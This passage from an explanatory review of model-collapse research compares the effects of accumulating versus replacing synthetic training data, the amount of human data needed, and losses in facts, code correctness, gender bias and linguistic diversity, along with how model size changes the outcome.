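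The regression proof assumes conditions more favourable than those of language modelling in two ways. Its inputs are always real, since the models only write labels, whereas a language model's successor learns from text that is synthetic throughout. Its errors are also random and independent from one generation to the next. Suppose instead that every model adds the same error b in the same direction, for example by writing a little too rarely about unusual subjects. The i-th batch then contributes b/i, so accumulation greatly slows the drift, but the total still reaches 2.93b after ten generations and grows without limit.

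Kernel density estimation, which Shumailov and colleagues had also used to demonstrate collapse, is an example of such drift. It places a small bump of probability on every data point, so drawing from it means picking an old point and moving it slightly. The data therefore spread out a little in every generation. Kazdan and colleagues note that in the simplest version, test loss may diverge very slowly even under accumulation, and that choosing the width of the bumps carefully prevents this. On some datasets, a little spreading filled gaps between the original points and brought test loss below that of a model fitted to real data alone.

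Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces. Under replacement, the generators eventually produced only a single face. Under accumulation, test error still rose, but much more slowly, and the generated faces kept major features such as gender but lost glasses and accessories. This counts as collapse under the definition based on a lost tail, even though the training set still included all the original photographs.

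### Language models under the three data rules

In their language-model experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 9 to 126 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories. The table below shows how test loss changed. They sampled the synthetic text at a temperature of 1.0 except in the second row.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 10, replacement |
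|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9M, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama-2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not reported |
| Llama-2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not reported |
| Llama-2, 126M | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, a loss of 2.91 to 18, and a loss of 9.85 to about 19,000. By the eighth generation of replacement, the largest model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". With accumulation, every model improved slightly, even though three quarters of the training text in generation 4 was synthetic.

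The extra training steps under accumulation may explain the improvement, since the models that had trained least gained most, so it is not good evidence that the synthetic stories taught the models anything. GPT-2 improved by 0.28 when each batch was a fifth of the usual size, but by only 0.12 when it passed through these smaller batches three times. But dataset size cannot explain the whole difference between the rules. When the synthetic set grew under replacement to match the size of the accumulated one, GPT-2's loss in generation 4 was 2.18, better than the 2.39 under ordinary replacement but much worse than the 1.74 under accumulation. The three conditions rank in the same order in the regression table.

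Kazdan and colleagues tested the data rules on larger models by fine-tuning Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset of instructions and responses. Each generation produced about 12,500 examples. Over ten generations, test loss rose under replacement but not under accumulation. The exact size of the rise is doubtful because the released Gemma-2-27B data contain the replayed random draws that Liu and Han found, which can speed up collapse on their own. The same contrast appeared in the TinyStories models, the bell curve and the kernel estimates, so the ranking of the rules does not depend on the Gemma runs.

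Kazdan and colleagues found the intermediate result for fixed-budget accumulation in all five settings they tested: the bell curve, kernel estimates, linear regression, TinyStories pretraining and Gemma fine-tuning. The loss typically levelled off, but at a higher value than under full accumulation.

The loss levels off even though later samples contain hardly any human data. In generation 50, a sample of 12,500 examples would contain about 250 from the original dataset. But the pool changes more and more slowly, because in generation t the newest batch makes up only 1/t of it. Each model's output carries the noise of its own small sample, but that output barely changes the pool from which the next model learns. For the mean of the bell curve, a rough calculation puts the final squared error near 3σ²/n, compared with 1.6σ²/n under full accumulation. The calculation assumes purely random errors,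 so a repeated bias would still build up. It also assumes that later batches are no larger than earlier ones. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an image-generation experiment by Martínez and colleagues (2023) in which quality fell despite accumulation, apparently only when each new synthetic batch was twice as large as everything collected before it.

### Does the amount of human data matter, or its share?

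The results for full accumulation suggest that the amount of human data matters more than its share. Kazdan and colleagues tested this in a single round of training. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on HelpSteer2, generated 100,000 completions, and kept the roughly 55,000 with at most 512 tokens. They then trained other Gemma models on mixtures of 128 to 12,000 human examples and up to tens of thousands of synthetic ones.

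Both the number of human examples and their share of the training data mattered. Taken alone, the number (entered as 1/√n) accounted for 59% of the variation in test loss, and the logarithm of the share accounted for 34%. With 1,024 human examples or fewer, adding some synthetic data lowered the loss, and the best amount was around 1,024 synthetic examples. With more human data, adding synthetic examples nearly always raised the loss, and removing them all sometimes lowered it more than doubling the number of human examples did.

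The small mixtures probably benefited because the model that wrote the synthetic examples had been fine-tuned on HelpSteer2, so its output could pass on information from human examples missing from the mixture. This explanation would not apply to a laboratory that had only a few human examples to begin with. The harm in the large mixtures does not show that the damage would build up over generations. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) goes further, arguing that even a small constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

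Other theoretical studies examine how much of the training data must be real to prevent collapse. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Bertrand and colleagues (2023) showed that models can remain stable with a constant mixture of real and synthetic data if the first model is close enough to the real distribution and the share of real data is large enough. The share needed therefore depends on the quality of the first model. Seddik and colleagues (2024) derived bounds on how far a statistical model of language can drift over the generations when the training data is entirely or partly synthetic.

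### Larger synthetic samples and fresh human text

A laboratory that had lost its human data could still try to limit the damage by generating more text in each successive generation. If generation t draws c_t · n points, the variance of an unbiased estimate is proportional to the sum of 1/c_t. This sum grows without limit if c_t grows in proportion to t, as the third case of the regression example showed, but it stays bounded if c_t grows like t^1.1 or any higher power. The sample size must therefore grow at least slightly faster than linearly.

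Biased estimates require much more data. Xu and colleagues analyse an example in which every estimate is too high by one over the square root of its sample size. These biases all have the same sign, so they add up, and the sum of 1/√c_t must now converge. If the sample size grows like t^(1+s), with s between 0 and 1, the estimate almost certainly ends up far from the truth. Growth like t^(2+s) is enough for any s above 0, if the first sample is also large. By generation ten, the synthetic set would have to be more than a hundred times the size of the original, which for TinyStories means over 47 billion tokens. Even this would not help if the bias did not shrink as the sample grew. Sampling at a temperature below 1 creates such a bias, because a larger sample only reproduces the distorted probabilities more exactly.

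Fresh human data in each generation is more effective, and a simple calculation shows how to weight it. Suppose that each generation receives n human observations and n synthetic ones, discards everything older, and estimates the mean as w times the human average plus 1 − w times the synthetic average. The variance is known, and all errors are in units of σ²/n. If the previous model had a squared error of e, the next one has

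w² + (1 − w)²(1 + e).

In the long run the error settles at (w² + (1 − w)²)/(1 − (1 − w)²). This is 1 if the model ignores the synthetic data and 0.667 with equal weights. The lowest error is about 0.618, reached when w is also about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. Synthetic data helps here only because it retains some information from human observations that are no longer available. A laboratory that kept all its human observations could average them, and its error would go to zero.

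Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, analyse a more realistic situation in which new human and synthetic data arrive together and nothing is ever discarded. In each generation, a fraction α of the new data is real and the rest comes from the latest model, but nobody knows which is which. The learner trains on the whole pool. If its error on n purely real samples would shrink at least as fast as n^(−p), then under recursive training the distance to the real distribution shrinks, up to a logarithmic factor, at least as fast as

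t^(−min(p, α)).

The exponent is α because a good model copies the pool, including its errors. If the pool is a distance D from the real distribution, the synthetic part of the next batch is about equally far off. The real part has no error, so the whole batch is at a distance of about (1 − α)D. Adding it to t earlier batches reduces the pool's distance by a fraction of roughly α/t, and repeated reductions of this size produce a decline like t^(−α). The learner limits the rate if α is larger than p, in which case synthetic data does not worsen it, and the inflow of human data limits the rate if α is smaller.

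The guarantee is weak when α is small. For a learner with p = 0.5, halving the bound takes 1,024 (2^10) times as many generations if the inflow is 10% human, but only four times as many if it is 60% human. With no inflow of human data, the exponent would be zero, which is consistent with the plateau under ordinary accumulation.

The human data also has to be representative. Wang and colleagues prove that if the human data always has the same bias, the models converge on the biased distribution. If the bias instead shrinks like t^(−q), the exponent becomes min(p, q, α), so early distortions fade only as fast as the slowest of the three processes.

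To test whether the theory describes language models, the same team fine-tuned a pretrained GPT model with 125 million parameters on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles than WikiText-2. Each of the 50 generations used 1,024 blocks of 1,024 tokens, of which 0%, 10% or 100% were human text. Without human text, the variety of phrases fell almost to zero and perplexity on human text kept getting worse. With 10% human text, variety largely survived and perplexity kept improving. That 10% was about 105,000 new human tokens per generation, or about 5 million over the whole run.

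But the experiment did not follow the theorem's rule. Each generation trained only on the newest mixture and continued from the previous model's parameters, which Wang and colleagues treat as a form of accumulation. No block of human text appeared twice, so part of the improvement may come from training on more of Wikipedia. The result is evidence that a steady supply of new human text helps in practice, but the experiment did not test the predicted rate.

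The theorem does not transfer directly to language models. It requires a particular kind of distance between distributions, and cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models, does not directly satisfy its assumptions, as acknowledged in the paper. It also requires the same rate p for every mixture that can arise in the pool, but no one has established such a rate for the way laboratories train large models. Synthetic text must be an unfiltered, unedited sample from the latest model, whereas people select and edit what they publish, and developers may use a verifier to decide which samples to keep. Finally, the rate describes how the error shrinks over many generations but not how large it is after five.

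When several models learn from each other, the origin of synthetic text matters as well as its amount. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) represents who supplies data to whom as a network. As the number of training cycles goes to infinity, a model collapses if and only if a path leads to it from what the paper classes as an unstable data source. In the paper's example, one model trains only on another's output but remains stable because the model that supplies it receives information only from stable sources. The share of synthetic text in a training set would therefore be a poor guide to the risk of collapse.

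### One real data point per generation

The smallest requirement in this literature is a single data point, which *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) found for exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the bell curve, the Poisson distribution and coin tosses. *Physical Review Letters* published the final version in May 2026, and Marsili's institute, ICTP, lists Di Sarra as a fourth author.

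These distributions have the form

f(s | θ) = exp(Σ θ_a φ_a(s))/Z(θ),

where the φ's are quantities that one can measure on an observation s, the θ's are parameters, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Maximum-likelihood fitting, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable, sets the model's average of each φ equal to its average in the data. The next sample has the same averages in expectation, but chance moves them a little. With no force pulling them back, bounded averages wander until they reach a value that they cannot leave. A coin model, for example, is stuck once a whole sample happens to land heads, like the die that always shows the same number.

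Jangjoo and colleagues then add m observations from an outside distribution q to the M synthetic ones at every retraining. For large M, the parameters no longer get stuck but keep moving, and the time they spend at each value follows the distribution

p(θ) ∝ exp(−2m · D(q | θ)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model describes the outside data. In the cases they tested, m = 1 was enough to prevent collapse. Surprisingly, M does not appear in the formula. A larger synthetic sample slows the wandering, but it does not drown out the one outside observation, which pulls in the same direction in every generation while the noise of the synthetic samples averages out.

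Avoiding collapse in this sense is a low standard. For a coin that lands heads with probability q, the formula reduces to a beta distribution with parameters 2mq and 2m(1 − q). If the coin is fair and each generation includes one real toss, this distribution is uniform. The model never gets stuck permanently, but in the long run its estimate of the probability of heads is as likely to be near 5% as near 50%. With ten real tosses per generation, the estimate is between about 39% and 61% roughly two thirds of the time.

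Rare outcomes need more human data. If a coin's true probability of heads is 10% and each generation includes one real toss, the model gives heads a probability below 1% nearly half of the time. The estimates stop clustering near zero only when 2mq reaches 1, where m is the number of real observations per generation and q is the outcome's true probability. The required number of real observations per generation is therefore about 1/(2q), or half a million for a one-in-a-million outcome. In this coin-toss model, the human data needed to preserve an outcome depends on how rare it is, not on the amount of synthetic data.

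A prior, a built-in preference for certain parameter values, can sometimes replace outside data. It prevented collapse in a model of interacting magnetic spins but not in the Poisson example, where the mean still fell to zero until the researchers added outside data. Even when a prior works, it pulls the model towards the values favored by whoever chose it, which may not be close to the truth.

King's College London, where Roudi works, describes the finding in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism* as a reason "why adding just one data point prevents them from generating gibberish". In the mathematics, every retraining has to include the real observation, although this wording could suggest that adding one human sentence once is enough. If later retrainings leave the observation out, the parameters start drifting again and eventually get stuck.

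A deeper obstacle to applying the result to language models is that its derivation assumes few parameters and many observations, an exact maximum-likelihood fit in every generation, and parameters whose effects the data can tell apart. Large language models have so many parameters that very different settings can produce the same text, and their training stops well before an exact fit. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that such networks operate in a very different regime and offer the theory as a source of testable predictions. According to *Знайдено спосіб подолати «дата-канібалізм» та колапс моделей штучного інтелекту*, a report in the Ukrainian computing publication Компьютерное Обозрение, the team has seen a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and plans to test large networks next.

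## Which abilities do language models lose first?

In most experiments, recursive training soon makes a model's wording less varied, and the model loses factual accuracy before fluency. The evidence for a general order of loss is patchy because each study tracks only a few abilities, and the models differ between studies. Some of these losses also occur when a model trains repeatedly on human text.

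*The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* was an early attempt to compare several kinds of loss. Over six generations of fine-tuning OPT-350M, lexical diversity (the range of words) and syntactic diversity (the range of sentence structures) fell more than semantic diversity (the range of meanings). Semantic diversity may have fallen less because a prompt often determines a text's topic but not its wording. The comparison is rough because the three kinds of diversity have different scales, so a 10% fall in one may not be as serious as a 10% fall in another.

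### Facts and fluency

A model can keep writing well-formed answers after it stops giving correct ones. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, using Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it for up to 15 generations on text from WikiText-2. In each generation, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training text was new continuations written by the previous model, and the rest was human text. They tested it on 500 questions about geography, history, religion and general facts from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams.

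One study divides the decline into three stages. In stage A, the model answers reliably and in the required form. In stage B, called knowledge collapse, the model still answers in that form but gets more and more facts wrong. In stage C, accuracy is at most 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the output becomes incoherent. When 25% of the training text was synthetic, the model stayed in stage A for a long time. With 50%, it reached stage B about midway. With 100%, it left stage A within a few generations and went on to stage C.

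One question was why the Spanish came to the Americas. In the 25% run, the generation 4 model gave the correct answer, territorial expansion, with a probability of 0.945. The generation 6 model was about as confident in a wrong answer, "escaping oppression at home", which it gave with a probability of 0.936. In the run with only synthetic text, the generation 4 model produced a phrase about "a brutal and brutal spectacle" instead of an answer. The example is not a clean comparison, because the paper shows generation 0 answering correctly in two of the three runs and wrongly in the third, even though it is the same unmodified model in all of them.

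The timing also depended on how the researchers worded the prompt. In tests on US history with 50% synthetic text, accuracy fell to the level of guessing in generation 6 when the prompt began with solved examples, in generation 7 when it contained only the question and lettered options, and in generation 8 when it asked for a short answer and listed the options without letters. Average accuracy over ten generations was 41%, 58% and 72%, respectively. These averages do not fit the analysis of variance in the same appendix, which implies a gap of only about seven points between the best and worst formats. The order of the formats is therefore better supported than the size of the differences, and the evidence comes from one subject in one small model.

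If the order is right, the generation 7 model could still answer some questions in one format that it got wrong in another. It would have kept some of the knowledge but been unable to use it when the prompt was more complicated. A test in a single format can therefore overstate how many facts a model has lost.

Keisha and colleagues tried no synthetic share below 25%, so they had no run on human text alone. Fine-tuning an instruction-following model on plain encyclopedia text could weaken its ability to answer questions, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

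### Working programs

Correctness is easier to check in code because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, trained four code models for five generations. In each generation, the current model wrote new programs, a verifier selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those for 3,000 steps. Each new set of programs replaced the previous training data.

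The experiment had three arrangements. The first had no verifier, and the second used a fixed rule, such as requiring that a program compile, or that it be at least 50 tokens long and not too repetitive. In the third, the model itself was the verifier and kept a quarter of the 20,000 programs it wrote. It kept either those most predictable to it or those for which it most strongly favored the label "good" over "bad". The table gives the share of problems solved at the first attempt on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with strict tests. For the second and third arrangements, it shows the version that did best.

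| Model | Start | Generation 5, no verifier | Generation 5, fixed rule | Generation 5, self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1B | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| StarCoder2, 3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama, 7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model lost more than a third of its initial score under every arrangement. Without a verifier, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from the highest score of the four models to the lowest.

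As with Gemma's answers, Qwen2.5-Coder's programs could keep valid syntax while becoming less correct. By generation 5, only 33% of its unfiltered programs ran. When a compile check was used to select the training data, 90% of the accepted programs ran, but the model kept only 23% of its original score on HumanEval, the version with fewer tests.

Song and colleagues expected self-review to stop working over time, and they prove that it must do so under one condition. Suppose that a model writes program c for task x with probability p(c | x), and that the verifier accepts it with probability r(x, c). The accepted programs then follow the distribution

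q(c | x) = p(c | x) · r(x, c) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If the verifier gives the same score to everything the model is likely to write, r and Z cancel. What remains is p(c | x), the distribution with no review. In the experiments, the models' scores for their own programs rose while the programs got worse, and the paper describes this as a rubber stamp.

Self-review did better than this description suggests. Even when all the scores have risen to a high level, a filter that always keeps the top quarter can still separate better programs from worse ones, as long as the scores differ. Self-review ended with the best HumanEval+ result in three of the four models. On MBPP+, a second set of problems, it did best only for SantaCoder, while StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no verifier. Self-review also had one advantage in the comparison, because it selected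 from 20,000 programs, while the compile check on Qwen2.5-Coder needed fewer than 5,600 to fill its quota. The experiments therefore do not show that self-review is worse than a fixed rule, although neither prevented the decline.

The models learned from generated programs in all three setups, so it is unclear how much they would have lost through equally long fine-tuning on a small set of human code.

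### Social bias

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied gender bias with a human-only control in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 27,752 human-written biographies split equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which replaced the old ones as training data for the next generation, and this continued for five generations. In one version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so it wrote about half of the training text. In another, it wrote whole biographies after reading three human examples.

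To measure bias, the researchers had the model read human biographies it had not seen in training and choose between the person's real profession and a related one. For each of the 28 professions, they took the difference between the model's accuracy on men and on women. They combined these differences into a root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight.

In the control, the model trained repeatedly on the same human biographies. The first row of the table shows the model after one round of training on human text, and each of the other rows shows it after four more rounds.

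| Training text in the four further rounds | MMLU accuracy | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 42.1% | 13.2 |
| Human biographies | 34.6% | 12.6 |
| Continuations of human openings | 33.8% | 20.4 |
| Whole synthetic biographies | 26.9% | 13.9 |

With human openings, MMLU accuracy fell by 8.3 points, but it also fell by 7.6 points in the control, so nearly all of the loss came from repeated training on a small, specialised dataset. Without the control, this loss could easily have been mistaken for an effect of synthetic text, and the findings on Gemma need the same caution. The gender gap, however, grew by more than half with synthetic continuations and shrank slightly in the control.

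Training on whole synthetic biographies damaged the model's general knowledge more than the control did. With these biographies, the gender gap rose to 18.8 points in the second generation and then fell. The model was also getting worse at recognising professions, and a model that guessed at random would have no gender gap, so the fall was hardly an improvement in fairness.

With human openings, attorneys and nurses accounted for about two thirds of the increase in the squared gender gap. The model's accuracy in telling attorneys from paralegals was 20.5 points higher for men at the start and 49 points higher after five generations. When telling nurses from physicians, it recognised female nurses more often than male ones, and that gap grew from 9 to 43 points. The gap stayed within about three points for comedians, DJs and photographers, and it changed direction for software engineers.

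Other measures give weaker support. The difference in average prediction error between men's and women's biographies grew about as much in the control as in the synthetic runs. SoFA, a gender stereotype score, doubled over five generations of synthetic continuations, but the published control does not include it. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a nearly identical alternative. This share rose at first but ended slightly below its starting value. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other abilities visibly decline. The first generation of synthetic continuations fits this, since the gender gap grew by 2.7 points while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2. However, the gap rose and fell across later generations, so the early rise is modest evidence for a fixed order.

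### The loop as repeated transmission

The statistical account of collapse explains why rare things disappear, but research on cultural evolution better explains what replaces them. In iterated learning, each person in a chain learns a language from the previous person's output, as each model in recursive training learns from the previous model's. Small preferences that all the learners share can accumulate until they shape the whole language.

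Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved a simple version of this. Suppose that every learner begins with the same prior probability p(h) for each possible grammar h. The learner observes some sentences d, picks a grammar at random according to its probability given those sentences, p(h | d), and uses it to produce sentences for the next learner. If the grammars in the chain already follow p(h), the next learner's grammar follows

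Σ_d p(d) · p(h | d) = p(h),

so the distribution no longer changes. Under fairly general conditions the chain reaches this state whatever language it started with. In the die example, by contrast, the copying has no preference for any face, and chance decides which one survives.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, derived five predictions from this theory and tested them on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They ran ten generations under replacement, with 50,000 passages in each, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model each time. They repeated every condition with five random seeds. The table shows the results for LLaMA-2 without a verifier, and the results for Mistral were similar.

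| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Rare sentence constructions disappear before common ones | After ten generations, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its variety and the commonest quarter 88% |
| Word forms become more regular | The share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87% in English, 48% to 70% in German and 71% to 91% in Turkish |
| Constructions that depend on context disappear before purely grammatical ones | They lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 |
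| Form and meaning match more systematically at first, then less | The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3 and fell to 0.31 by generation 10 |
| Word frequencies fall less steeply from common to rare words | The exponent of the frequency curve fell from 1.07 to 0.82 |

The models regularised rare irregular verbs before common ones. By generation 3 they were writing "wringed" for "wrung", while the very common "went" was still correct 94% of the time in generation 10. People also regularise rare forms first in laboratory experiments where each person learns a language from the previous learner's output, and LLaMA-2's regularisation curve closely matched a published human one (R² = 0.94).

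It is less clear that the theory explains some of the other results. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Mary who called", disappear first. Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary model collapse cannot explain this because it predicts uniform decline. But the usual statistical account also predicts that rare things disappear first, and in their data more frequent constructions tended to survive longer (a correlation of 0.73). Rarity may therefore explain much of the difference. The flatter frequency curve is also ambiguous, because it can mean that a model uses its remaining words more evenly, as Srivastava's GPT-2 did.

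The paper treats the rise and fall in the match between form and meaning as the decisive test. This match is high when sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures. According to the theory, pressure to be easy to learn first makes a language more systematic, then makes it too simple to express much unless something also rewards successful communication. The early rise could also have occurred because the models were removing irregularities from messy human text, so the researchers repeated the experiment with an artificial, perfectly regular starting text.

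In that control, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The fall is clear, but the rise of 0.02 is only half the 0.04 spread among the five ordinary runs in generation 10. Losing unusual constructions could also raise the score for a while by leaving mostly common, predictable ones. A verifier that selected passages for how well they conveyed information kept the score at 0.48, as the theory predicts, whereas random selection made no difference. But an ordinary quality filter might have the same effect for reasons unrelated to cultural evolution.

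The final outputs of different runs provide better evidence. Chance differences in sampling should make separate runs diverge, but these runs became more alike, and a measure of the distance between their outputs fell by more than half. Runs that started from natural and regular texts also ended with nearly the same score. This points to a shared bias, though not necessarily in what the models find easy to learn. All runs sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely continuations, which pushes every run towards common forms. When the researchers changed the temperature, regular English forms reached 92% at 0.5 and 81% at 1.0. Sampling therefore contributed to the effect, but lower temperature cannot explain all of it.

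### Separate causes, and what perplexity would register

These results probably have several causes. In one version of the biography study, each generation started from the same model instead of continuing from the last one. With human openings, MMLU accuracy after five generations was 39.1% in this version instead of 32.1%, so much of the loss of general knowledge came from changes that built up in the model's parameters. The gender gap was still 17.9 points, compared with 19.4, so bias could pass from one generation to the next through the text alone.

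The text also carries the loss of rare constructions from one generation to the next, since Guo and colleagues used a fresh model each time. Bias may be part of the same process if recursive training strengthens associations that are already common. But the attorney gap does not fit the idea that models return to their original associations. The released Qwen model had almost no such gap until it was trained on human biographies, and the gap then grew with training on synthetic ones.

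Training also rewards a model for reproducing the programs it sees, whether or not they work, so the model can learn errors that the verifier misses. This can happen with common kinds of program as well as rare ones.

Perplexity would have revealed only some of these losses. In the Gemma run with only synthetic text, perplexity on human text rose sharply as the answers broke down, but perplexity on the model's own text stayed stable between generations 5 and 10 even as its writing became repetitive. Proskurina and colleagues measured perplexity on the text used for training in each generation. With human openings, it fell from 16.1 to 10.6 while bias increased, and it also fell in the human control, to 12.0. Because these figures measure fit to the current training data, they don't show whether perplexity on unseen human biographies would have revealed the increase in bias.

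Low perplexity was a poor sign that code was correct. Selecting the programs with the lowest perplexity under Code Llama left its HumanEval+ score the same as using no verifier. Perplexity would also hardly reveal the loss of a rare verb form such as "wrung", because it is averaged over all tokens.

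## Do architecture and model size make a difference?

Size can make a difference, but larger models deteriorate less in some experiments and more in others. There is less evidence about other aspects of a model's design. One difficulty is that "architecture" can mean several things: the type of network, the number of parameters, whether training starts from pretrained or random weights, whether fine-tuning changes all the weights or only a small add-on (as in LoRA), and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Two models from different companies may differ in all of these and in their pretraining data, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

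### An error that more data does not remove

The main theory about size comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*. They study a regression problem with two kinds of example. Real examples have labels y = x · w₁ + noise, and synthetic ones have labels y = x · w₂ + noise, where w₂ differs from the true coefficients w₁ because the model that produced the labels was imperfect. The size of this imperfection is

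c² = average of (x · w₂ − x · w₁)².

One model then trains once on a mixture of n examples, a share p₂ of them synthetic, with no information about which are which.

If both kinds of example have the same distribution of inputs, and data is unlimited, the fitted coefficients are the average of the two sets, weighted by their shares: w₁ + p₂(w₂ − w₁). The test error above the unavoidable noise is therefore

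p₂² · c².

With real data alone, the error would keep falling roughly as σ²d/n, where d is the number of features and σ² is the variance of the noise. With the mixture, the error stops falling at this floor, however large the dataset. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse, using the definition based on a changed scaling law. Giving less weight to examples known to be synthetic lowers the floor, but removes it only if their combined weight shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

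According to the published abstract of *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), a synthetic share of 0.1% can have this effect, while the October 2024 preprint gave 1%. In the formula, any share above zero leaves a floor, but the floor depends on the square of the share and can be extremely low. The table uses c² = σ², the case where synthetic labels are off by as much as ordinary noise.

| Synthetic share | Error floor | Examples per feature at which ordinary estimation error has fallen to the floor |
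|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01σ² | about 100 |
| 1% | 0.0001σ² | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001σ² | about 1,000,000 |

If 0.1% of the training data is synthetic, the dataset must have about a million examples per feature before the synthetic data causes half of the remaining error. The claim about tiny shares is correct in the limit of unlimited data, but it does not mean that a 0.1% share does noticeable harm in a dataset of ordinary size.

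The floor is consistent with the bounded error under accumulation, because the floor is a lower limit and the bound is an upper limit. With 100 features, a noise variance of 1 and 1,000 human examples, the first model's error is about 0.111. Under accumulation, the error of all later models stays between 0.111 and 0.183, whereas more human data would bring it towards zero. This counts as collapse if the word means that extra data stops helping, but not if it means that the error grows without limit.

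Dohmatob and colleagues also hold c² constant while the dataset grows. In practice, more human data could produce a better source model, which would lower both c² and the floor. Wang and colleagues could prove that the error shrinks towards zero when a constant fraction of new data is human because, in their setting, the synthetic data always comes from the latest model, which keeps improving.

### Why a larger model can suffer more

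To study size, Dohmatob and colleagues replace the full regression with a simplified neural network,

f(x) = v · Sx,

where S is a fixed random matrix that turns the d features into m new ones, and training adjusts only the m numbers in v. The size of the model is m.

The simplest case has independent features of equal variance, m no greater than d, and far more examples than parameters. The model can then represent, on average, a fraction m/d of any pattern in the labels, measured by squared size. This applies to the true pattern and equally to the error in the synthetic labels. If r² is the average squared size of the true pattern, the test error above noise is

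(1 − m/d) · r² + (m/d) · p₂²c².

The first term measures what the model is too small to learn, and the second measures the error it has learned from synthetic data. A larger model reduces the first term but increases the second.

Suppose that r² = 1, half of the data is synthetic and c² = 1. A model with m/d = 0.2 has an error of 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85, and one with m/d = 0.8 has an error of 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. The synthetic data adds four times as much error to the larger model, but its total error is still less than half that of the smaller one. If the synthetic labels are much worse, with c² = 8, the errors become 1.2 and 1.8, and the smaller model is better. "Larger models amplify collapse" can therefore mean that synthetic data increases their error more, compared with clean training, or that they end up worse than smaller models. The second happens only if the synthetic data is bad enough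 or makes up enough of the training data.

Test error peaks at the interpolation threshold, m = n, where the model has just enough parameters to reproduce every training label exactly. An exact fit there requires extreme coefficients, which magnify both the noise and the synthetic errors. Beyond the threshold, many solutions fit the labels exactly, and the fitting method produces one with small coefficients. Extra parameters then make the fit smoother, so synthetic data may harm a larger model less, although some harm remains.

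The threshold depends on the amount of data, so the same model can be on either side of it. A model with a million parameters is above the threshold with 100,000 examples and below it with ten million. The paper's wording can be confusing because "beyond the interpolation threshold" refers to larger models in the abstract, while a similar phrase refers to larger datasets in the discussion of the theory.

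Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory with GPT-2 models on BabyStories, a collection of simple stories. When they trained the 124-million-parameter version on mixed data, they again found that a small synthetic share was enough for collapse in their sense. To test the effect of size, they trained models with 12, 18 and 24 layers entirely on synthetic stories. The deeper models did better on small datasets, but beyond a certain dataset size they fitted the synthetic text too closely and did worse than the shallower ones. This crossover agrees with the theory, in which more data moves a model from above the threshold to below it. But these runs included no human stories, so they do not show whether a larger model tolerates a small synthetic share better.

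*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), which studies one round of pretraining on mixed data, calls such language experiments simplistic and points to a large gap between forecasts of collapse and developers' progress with synthetic data. Its own results partly support the theory. Most of the benefits came from synthetic text that rephrased existing documents. Newly generated textbook-style text often made models worse, even when much of the mixture was natural text, and the results followed patterns known from work on collapse. In the regression model, a rephrased document probably stays closer to human text and so has a smaller c². The quality of the synthetic text may therefore matter more than the size of the model trained on it.

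### Size in recursive training

Two experiments on recursive training suggest opposite effects of model size. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* compared OPT-125M with OPT-350M, and GPT-2 with GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). Each model was fine-tuned on WikiText-2 and then, for further rounds, on its own output, which replaced the previous round's training data. In both families, the larger model started with lower perplexity on human text, but its perplexity rose more steeply in later generations.

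The same study also trained groups of 16 models, which pooled their output in every round and each received a sixteenth of it. In these groups, the larger models had lower perplexity than the smaller ones throughout, so greater size was harmful with one arrangement of the data and helpful with another. The researchers suggest that training improves a model if the data is closer to the truth than the model already is, makes it worse if the data is further away, and has a stronger effect on larger models in both cases. This fits the results, but the researchers proposed it to explain them and describe their measure of data quality as a heuristic.

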